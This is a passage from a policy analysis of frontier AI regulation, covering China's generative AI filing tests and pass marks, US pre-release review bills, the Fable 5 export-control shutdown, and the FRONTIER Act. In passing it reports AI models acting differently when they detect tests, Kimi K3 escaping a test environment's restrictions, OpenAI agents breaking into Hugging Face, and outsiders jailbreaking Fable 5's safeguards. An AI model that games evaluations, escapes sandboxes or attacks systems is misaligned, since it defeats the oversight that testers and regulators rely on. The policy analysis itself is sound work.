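This supports the Commission's decision to back a detailed Code instead of leaving developers to interpret Article 55 for themselves. It also counts against leaving other rules unclear. Nobody yet knows whether the AI Act covers a model that is being tested, so a cautious developer might move its riskier tests out of Europe, where they would be no safer and the Commission would find them harder to inspect.

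In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Grennan and Town examined whether testing before release is worth the delay. They studied coronary stents, small tubes that keep arteries open. The US required much more testing than the EU, so European patients got new stents sooner, but their doctors had to learn from experience which ones worked well. Grennan and Town estimate that the American requirements were close to the best balance between access and information, and that Europe would have gained from requiring more testing.

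A stent trial measures something doctors care about, such as whether the artery stays open, in a device that doesn't change afterwards. Tests of frontier models are less informative, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Passing therefore gives buyers less reason to trust a model, and until the tests improve, mandatory testing will probably raise adoption less for AI than it did for stents.

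## China's tests before public release and the argument from international competition

China requires companies to test a generative AI service against numerical pass marks before offering it to the public, a rule that Western legislators have mostly avoided. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, enacted in July 2023, cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities.

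China is also the rival that opponents of American mandates usually have in mind when they warn that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead.

### Who has to file

A company files through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. If its product only calls a model that another company has already filed, the company can use a simpler local procedure called registration.

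The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains that the Measures do not apply to companies that develop AI or use it internally without offering it to the public. They would therefore not cover an incident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

The regulator can also have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. In practice, foreign companies in China mostly build on Chinese models. Mercedes-Benz, for example, based its in-car assistant there on a ByteDance model. The regime therefore burdens Chinese developers but also protects them from American competition.

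### The test and its pass marks

The details of the assessment first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It is numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect in November 2025.

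Both documents list 31 risks. The company writes at least 2,000 questions designed to reveal them, with a minimum of 50 for each of the 17 political, violent and discriminatory risks and 20 for each of the other 14. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It is supposed to update all of these monthly. It then draws random samples and checks the results:

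| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
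| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A model that refused every sensitive question would pass the fifth test but fail the sixth, which must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A frontier safety test could similarly require models to answer legitimate biology questions, so that developers don't make them useless to biologists.

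A model can reach the 90% pass mark even if it fails every question about a particular risk. Suppose a company writes exactly 2,000 questions, 20 of them about endangering someone's health. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of those. A model that gave a dangerous answer to all ten, and made no other mistakes, would score 99%. It could fail every question on ten risks with that many questions each and still pass. This may be tolerable for insults or trade secrets, but a test for help with weapons would need a separate pass mark for each risk.

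The samples are also too small to rule out rare failures. Even if a model refused all 300 questions it should refuse, the company could be 95% confident only that the model would answer fewer than about 1% of such questions. Even that rate could be disastrous if the questions were about how to spread a pathogen.

The company can do the whole assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Under the 2024 document, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report on an in-house assessment. The company can report that it failed a requirement if it explains why and describes how it plans to comply. The document does not specify whether the regulator would then accept the filing.

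The company also chooses the test questions. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible, but if the company reuses those questions in its final assessment, the score will make the model look safer than it is.

### What the tests look for

The first group of risks on the list covers violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, encouraging separatism or harming the national image. It also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The scholars Zou and Zhang say the Measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content. The human rights group HRIC (2026) reports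 that political requirements are increasingly part of the design of Chinese AI systems.

The 2024 document told companies to pay close attention to the risk that AI could deceive humans, copy or modify itself, or be used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no questions, sample size or pass mark for any of these. The requirements in the 2025 standard leave out even that general instruction, but include checks for hidden backdoors in models.

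A written test would miss much of the risk from agents, because a company that only reads a model's answers will not find out what the model does when it has software tools and meets an obstacle. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

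### Wider rules in 2026

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. The Straits Times reports that a government-backed safety framework in 2024 acknowledged that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and that a 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a principle. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

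In July, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. It addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

The most concrete change came in trade policy on 16 October, when the commerce ministry proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of leading models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would count as leading if it used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The draft would also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

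Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot then released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. This suggests that a government can influence how companies build models even before a rule is final. But the companies had other reasons to do this. Security researchers had just reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and American developers had been restricting their most cyber-capable models for months.

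The draft is also only partly a safety measure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk, however, considers the controls on frontier models mainly a way to protect intellectual property.

China still had no national AI law in early November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The state planning agency had just promised to speed up work on one, with safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Companies would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but would get transition periods and supervised trials to reduce the burden, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). "Whole life cycle" could include the internal testing that the 2023 Measures leave out, but officials have not published the details.

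### How many services have filed

CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest totals. The earlier figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
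| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. The monthly rate doesn't show how long each filing took, since a regulator with a year's backlog could still clear 50 a month. The CAC announcement omits the average wait and the number of failed applications, so outsiders cannot tell how much the test delays companies or how often it stops them.

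Many products break the rules anyway. The law firm Merits & Tree reports that the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products in the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign. That is over ten times the number of services that had completed filing by the end of August.

### The argument from international competition

President Trump has resisted anything that could hold back AI companies, partly because he considers the industry critical to global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The argument that a safety mandate in one country hands the lead to another has four premises:

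1. The mandate makes that country's developers noticeably slower.
2. Their foreign rivals carry on at the same speed.
3. The lost time is greater than the lead, so the rivals overtake them.
4. This would be worse than the harm the mandate prevents.

China's filing regime is some evidence against the first premise, at least in its strongest form, because Chinese AI companies have grown quickly despite mandatory tests. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國生成式人工智能用戶規模突破7億人，普及率超50%* (2026), an official report put the number of generative AI users at more than 700 million and investment in the first half of 2026 at 182% of the 2025 total. ifeng cites research that found Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones.

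But China's tests probably cost much less than those that Western supporters of mandates want. If checking an answer takes five minutes and checking an item of training data takes one, a single employee could do all the checks by hand in about 200 hours, or five weeks. Writing the questions and training the model to pass would take longer, but the company would not need a laboratory or a team of biologists. So China's growth is weak evidence about what a serious test for weapons risks would cost.

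The second premise is partly wrong, because Chinese developers must follow rules too. However, if American developers had to test for catastrophic risks, they would face a requirement that their Chinese rivals mostly do not. American compute thresholds can create this imbalance even within the United States. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. On those estimates, a Chinese developer could sell its best released model in California without any duties under SB 53. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover the largest Chinese models.

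### Why the gap does not measure regulation

Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models some months behind American ones. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this gap to show whether mandatory tests slow a country's AI development. Opponents of mandates could still blame China's rules for the gap, and supporters could reply that China has stayed remarkably close despite them.

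Chips are the most obvious difference. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and the US government has extended them to some overseas data centres that Chinese companies use, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Subsidies, by contrast, help Chinese companies. Shanghai's industry commission offers companies vouchers towards renting computing power, using other developers' models and buying training data (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). Talent matters too, and some researchers move between the countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, for example, used to work at OpenAI.

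Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind. Chip shortages might have added ten months of delay and regulation one, while subsidies saved three. Alternatively, chip shortages might have added seven months and regulation four, with subsidies still saving three. Both combinations produce an eight-month gap, so its size alone does not show how much delay regulation caused.

A better method would be to compare when the same model reached users in different countries, as GovAI did for Europe. For China, researchers would also need to know when each company applied to file and when its model was otherwise ready to launch.

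### Whether the American lead leaves room for testing

In response to the third premise, supporters of mandates argue that the United States is far enough ahead to require some testing without losing its lead. How true this is depends on whether a mandate delays releases or slows research.

Suppose one country leads another by six months and requires every new model to spend four weeks with outside evaluators. If developers keep working on the next model during the tests, the delays do not add up from one release to the next, so the country's lead in released models falls to about five months and stays there.

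A rule that slows research is different, because the lead keeps shrinking. If the two countries would otherwise advance equally fast, then:

time until the rival catches up = lead ÷ share of speed lost

American developers with a six-month lead would stay ahead for five years if they slowed down by 10%, but for only one year if they slowed down by half.

A test before public release mostly just delays the release. A test before internal use could also slow research, because developers now use their own models to write code. The competition argument is therefore strongest against rules on internal use, but supporters have good reason to want those rules after the break-ins of 2026.

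Opponents can also answer that the lead may be smaller than it looks, since benchmarks may be incomplete, and that a Chinese company might make an unexpected breakthrough. Safeguards can also lead customers to choose rivals' models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

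Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants to slow frontier AI development, accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so he wants to make that lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. If any lead might be too small, the competition argument will always rule out a mandate that causes any delay. Opponents who use this argument should say how large a lead they would accept as enough.

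Also, Chinese developers might not keep up their pace if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk calls them fast followers. If they learn partly by imitating American models, later American releases would delay them too, unless they made their own breakthroughs.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the danger. A country that fears another government's cyberattacks has good reason to want the better model. Having the better model matters less if the danger is losing control of it, because a disaster caused by whoever is ahead could hurt everyone. China's state security minister has raised the first concern about American models, warning that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten his country's infrastructure. If both governments reason this way, each can use the other as an excuse for not regulating.

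A rule that bound every team could solve this problem in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. In September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to ifeng. Neither step requires developers in either country to test anything. A joint testing rule would also require each government to check the other's compliance, which would be difficult because the most dangerous models may be unreleased.

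## Government review before release in the United States

In China, a company tests its own service and files the results with a regulator. Most American proposals for review before release would have the government do the testing, and some would let officials hold a model back. Congress has passed none of them, but in June 2026 the government used a law meant for exports to force two models offline.

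### From licences to security reviews

The idea had support from the industry at first. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave three reasons in *Frontier AI Regulation* why waiting until after release might be too late: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers have trouble making a released model reliably safe, and a model can spread quickly once somebody steals or copies it. The paper proposed safety standards, mandatory reporting and a regulator to enforce both, possibly by issuing licences.

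A government can license companies, as it licenses pilots, or approve each model, as it approves each drug. Critics of company licences fear that they would keep out new competitors, and later American bills have mostly concerned individual models. Altman changed his mind, and by May 2025 he was telling senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

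President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was less strict than a licensing requirement, because developers had to report their safety tests but did not have to wait for permission. The order imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Boak (2024) covered the start of the reporting in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. A bill in the 2023–2024 U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, but it did not become law.

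In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the subcommittee where Altman testified, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and parameters on request. They could not release a model, even as a free download, without taking part in the testing.

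The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, equal to charging SB 53's maximum fine every day. The biggest developers could easily afford this, although Biometric Update considers it enough to hurt the largest companies.

The bill also seems to set no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully but got very poor results could apparently still release its model. The department would use the results to propose permanent rules within 360 days, possibly including licences. If tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, the department's options would include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

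The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, is closer to an approval system. MeriTalk describes the process:

1. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, the developer gives the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it. The developer also shares information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
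2. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It may take another 30 days.
3. The developer carries out the NSA's recommendations and can then release the model.
4. If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

Gottheimer says private testers can help but lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he denies that the bill is about "stopping AI or stifling innovation".

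The workload looks manageable if the definition of a covered model is narrow. The four developers in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* released about 47 models a year. If every one had needed a 30-day review, the NSA would have had about four under way at any time. But the bill also covers substantial modifications, and developers update their models frequently, so a loose definition could require more reviews than the agency can handle.

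A compulsory review would probably also face a constitutional challenge, because American courts distrust rules that make people ask permission before publishing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film licensing systems to provide a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. The NSA's deadline would help with speed, but the developer would still need a way to appeal.

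The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again.

### Testing by agreement

The government already tests frontier models with their developers' consent, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this testing. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

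CAISI cannot refuse a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and left out some frontier developers. Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, so a president could close it fairly easily. A draft House bill would authorise it and allow it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

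In May, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the administration's plans for frontier models to drug approval. The order President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. The Hoover Institution describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he had withdrawn.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

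The review would apparently not cover a model that posed no hacking risk but was very good at designing pathogens. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive information about models would attract attackers.

A White House official confirmed in August that the detailed framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House kept it secret. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models.

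The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Keeping the threshold secret is much harder to defend. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable, but points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies could therefore work out whether the rules applied to them.

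The scheme may also be less voluntary than it sounds. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because resisting would leave them worse off. They had seen what happened to Anthropic ten days after the president signed the order.

### How export controls took two models offline

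On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security directed Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5, its newest public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted version. The bureau can require licences for exports of sensitive technology. American law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even within the United States, so the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

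Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the directive, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not mention.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Press reports said Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) describes the problem as a route to Mythos 5 that made the White House worry about Chinese access.

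Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that there was little danger. The company says that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any trick. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check.

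On 30 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so the next developer can't tell what it would have to do to avoid the same restrictions.

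The shutdown disrupted customers who had built Fable 5 into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every tool that could call the two models, directly or indirectly, and find out which foreign employees had access to them. A customer can keep using its old model while a new one is delayed, but has to find a replacement immediately if the model it relies on is shut off on a Friday evening.

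Export controls were a poor tool for this because they normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, as the Atlantic Council explains, whereas this directive covered anything a foreigner might do with the models. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A few days earlier, Heath (2026) had similarly criticized the June order in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

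An anonymous White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. If that is true, the government may have felt it had no better option. But the EU, which can act quickly in an emergency, normally gives a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

The Fable 5 episode showed that officials can already stop a release, with less notice and explanation than a decent statute would require. The comparison that opponents of a licensing law tend to make, between such a law and no government control at all, therefore seems wrong. By the end of June, some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process.

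A new law would not automatically fix this, however. The disclaimer in the June order applied only to the voluntary scheme, not to the export powers. Unless Congress also limited those powers, a developer could pass the NSA's review and still receive a directive under them.

### Orders to shut a model down

Under a shutdown power, developers can release models without permission, and the government steps in only when something goes wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed one in July, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that the bill would also let the government restrict risky models.

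The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order them to do so if it judged a model capable of catastrophic harm. Asianet Newsable reports that the bill would cover models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and that earn their companies at least $500 million a year. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

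The larger fine is about 11% of what Anthropic was reportedly earning each day in August. A company might therefore find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to switch off its main product, though it would be publicly defying the government.

The more serious problem is that officials have to know about a danger before they can order anything. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, when a shutdown order would have been too late. The power would work better if developers also had to monitor agents and report incidents quickly. It would not help with copies of a model that its developer no longer controls.

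A shutdown power imposes almost no burden when officials don't use it, so some people support it who might not accept a licensing system. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### The two errors of an approval system

Any official who decides whether to approve a product can err by approving something dangerous or by delaying something useful. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades.

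The best-known success is the case of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market from 1960 by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more evidence. Under the law at the time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, but the period started again each time she found the application incomplete.

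Congress abolished automatic approval for new drugs in 1962. The American AI Security Act would introduce something similar for AI, so a busy or understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. Without a deadline, though, the agency could block a model for as long as it failed to decide. Congress could reduce both problems by keeping the deadline but letting the NSA ask a court for more time when it had found a specific danger.

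The 1962 law made companies prove that new drugs worked, as well as that they were safe. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half, with little sign that those that were introduced were any better. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing or delayed drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

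His critique is still the main economic argument against approval systems. Part of it is that officials who want to avoid blame will be too cautious. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims appear in newspapers, but when it delays a good one, the people who die waiting usually never know that it could have saved them.

Other economists questioned how much of the fall was due to the law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, though by less than in the United States. Peltzman studied a requirement to show that drugs work, which is a much heavier burden than showing that they are safe, and nobody is proposing that developers prove a chatbot useful before selling it. Grennan and Town's more favourable result for stents suggests that the right amount of testing differs between products.

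AI differs from drugs in ways that support both the case for review before release and the case against it. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, while an AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used the model, so approving a bad model could be far worse. But a drug can stay useful for decades, while a frontier model may lead the field for only a few months. If a model would be the best available for six months, a 60-day review uses up a third of that time. A delay can also leave hospitals and power companies without a tool that would help them find their security flaws.

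### When a review is worth the delay

A simple formula puts the two errors on the same scale. A review pays for itself when:

p × d × H > C

Here p is the chance that a model has a flaw that would cause a disaster, d is the chance that the review catches it in time, H is the harm the disaster would do, and C is what the delay costs the developer and its customers. Suppose a 30-day review costs $300 million in delay and catches 60% of serious flaws, and a disaster would do $20 billion of damage. Then:

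p > $300 million ÷ (60% × $20 billion) = 2.5%

The review is worth doing if more than one model in 40 would otherwise cause such a disaster. Nobody knows the true figure, but the formula shows which disagreements matter most. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of a serious flaw at which review pays |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5% |
| The review takes 60 days and costs $600 million | 5% |
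| The developer would have caught most of the same flaws itself, so d is only 20% | 7.5% |
| The review also holds up 5% of safe models, at an extra cost of $2 billion each | 3.3% |
| The disaster would do $200 billion of damage | 0.25% |

The size of the disaster matters more than anything else in the table. Someone who thinks AI could plausibly start a pandemic will support a review that looks absurd to someone worried about data leaks, even if the two agree on everything else.

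The formula also supports checking models quickly before deciding which ones need a full review. Suppose a three-day test cost $30 million in delay and one model in five then needed the full 30-day review. The average cost would fall from $300 million to $90 million, and the review would be worth its cost at a chance of only 0.75%, provided the quick test missed nothing important. The NSA's classified test for "covered frontier models" could in principle serve as the quick test. A fixed compute threshold is a cruder way to choose which models to review.

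The formula also applies to Fable 5. At the same $10 million a day, the nineteen-day shutdown cost $190 million, though the real cost was probably higher because customers were already relying on the model. If the shutdown was certain to prevent a $20 billion disaster, it was worthwhile as long as the chance of that disaster without it was above about 1%. But if attackers could have got the same help from other models, as Anthropic claims, the shutdown prevented almost nothing and d was close to zero. The case for the shutdown therefore depends on what Fable 5 could do that its competitors couldn't, which the government never explained.

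### Whether the tests predict real behaviour

The strongest technical objection to review before release is that d may be much lower than 60%. Testers have a few weeks, while millions of users have months to try things that no tester thought of. Customers also connect models to tools and data that the testers never had. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test than they do after release.

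Fable 5 had already been through something like a government review. Anthropic says that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping to test its safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Outsiders later found a narrower jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that this would probably happen, since it doubts that anyone can yet make safeguards perfect.

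If the tests catch only 10% of serious flaws, the benefits of the review in the example exceed its costs only when more than 15% of models have such a flaw. Passing would also be weak evidence of safety. Suppose 2.5% of models have a serious flaw. If the tests catch 60% of these flaws, a model that passes still has about a 1% chance of having one. If they catch 10%, the chance is about 2.3%, barely below the original 2.5%. The review could do harm if customers took a pass as proof of safety and dropped their own precautions.

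Supporters can reply that tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model writes working code for attacking a power station during a test, it has that ability, whether or not the test was realistic. The government could reasonably hold back models that fail without claiming that the others are safe.

Access to a model's parameters would also improve testing. A tester who can only type questions may miss an ability that the model conceals or that its safeguards block. With the parameters, the tester can remove the safeguards and train the model to perform as well as it can on the task. Developers can refuse this access under a voluntary scheme. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give it to the Department of Energy and require the department's testers to use attacks at least as strong as those they expected from outsiders.

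Companies rely partly on the same kinds of tests when deciding whether to release a model. If the tests are too unreliable for the government to use, as some opponents argue, that is at least as strong a reason for more caution as for leaving the decision to the company.

The most sensible response is to treat testing as one of several checks. Daniel Ho of Stanford says testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", and wants the government to collect reports of harm afterwards, as it does for drugs. Biometric Update notes that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no standing system for collecting such reports. Releasing a model to a limited group first, as the June order encourages, would also reveal some problems before they reached everyone.

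These later checks work only if the developer can still withdraw or repair the model. The case for a compulsory test, and for giving the testers more than 30 days, is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

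## The FRONTIER Act: licensed private auditors and federal override of state law

The American AI Security Act would have government officials test frontier models. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would mostly leave the checking to private organisations, which the government would license and the largest developers would have to hire. The original version would also override state frontier safety laws.

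Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It began as part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. They split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### Covered developers and their duties

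The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers above 10^26 operations and groups them by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Each group in the table also has the duties of the group above it.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, hire a yearly compliance auditor |
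| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor of the bill, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that linking the rules to research spending spares start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a similar trigger. But under the bill, a developer has to meet both the spending test and the sales test, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion of investors' money and sold almost nothing would have only the lightest duties.

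A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, apparently without a Senate vote. The under secretary could raise the thresholds as computing gets cheaper but could not lower them to cover a small, dangerous model. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that its thresholds could miss such models.

The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This could fix the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a developer can comply by writing a framework that promises very little and following it.

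Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York and Illinois, but more incidents would count. They would have to report loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and unauthorised access to a model's parameters. The break-ins of 2026 would probably have qualified, although the bill does not define loss of control. OpenAI, which told California it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, might have had to report each case.

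The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed $100 million to make skipping a promised test unprofitable. If a court treated the skipped test as a continuing violation, the maximum fine would reach $100 million after 100 days.

### Orders to suspend a model

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. An order would work like this:

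1. The secretary issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The secretary can replace it with a final order, giving written reasons. This lasts 90 days and is renewable if the secretary makes a new finding.
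4. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court in Washington.

Anyone who disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This would be the only legal way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they may have done with Fable 5. Congress would receive a copy of any order within three days.

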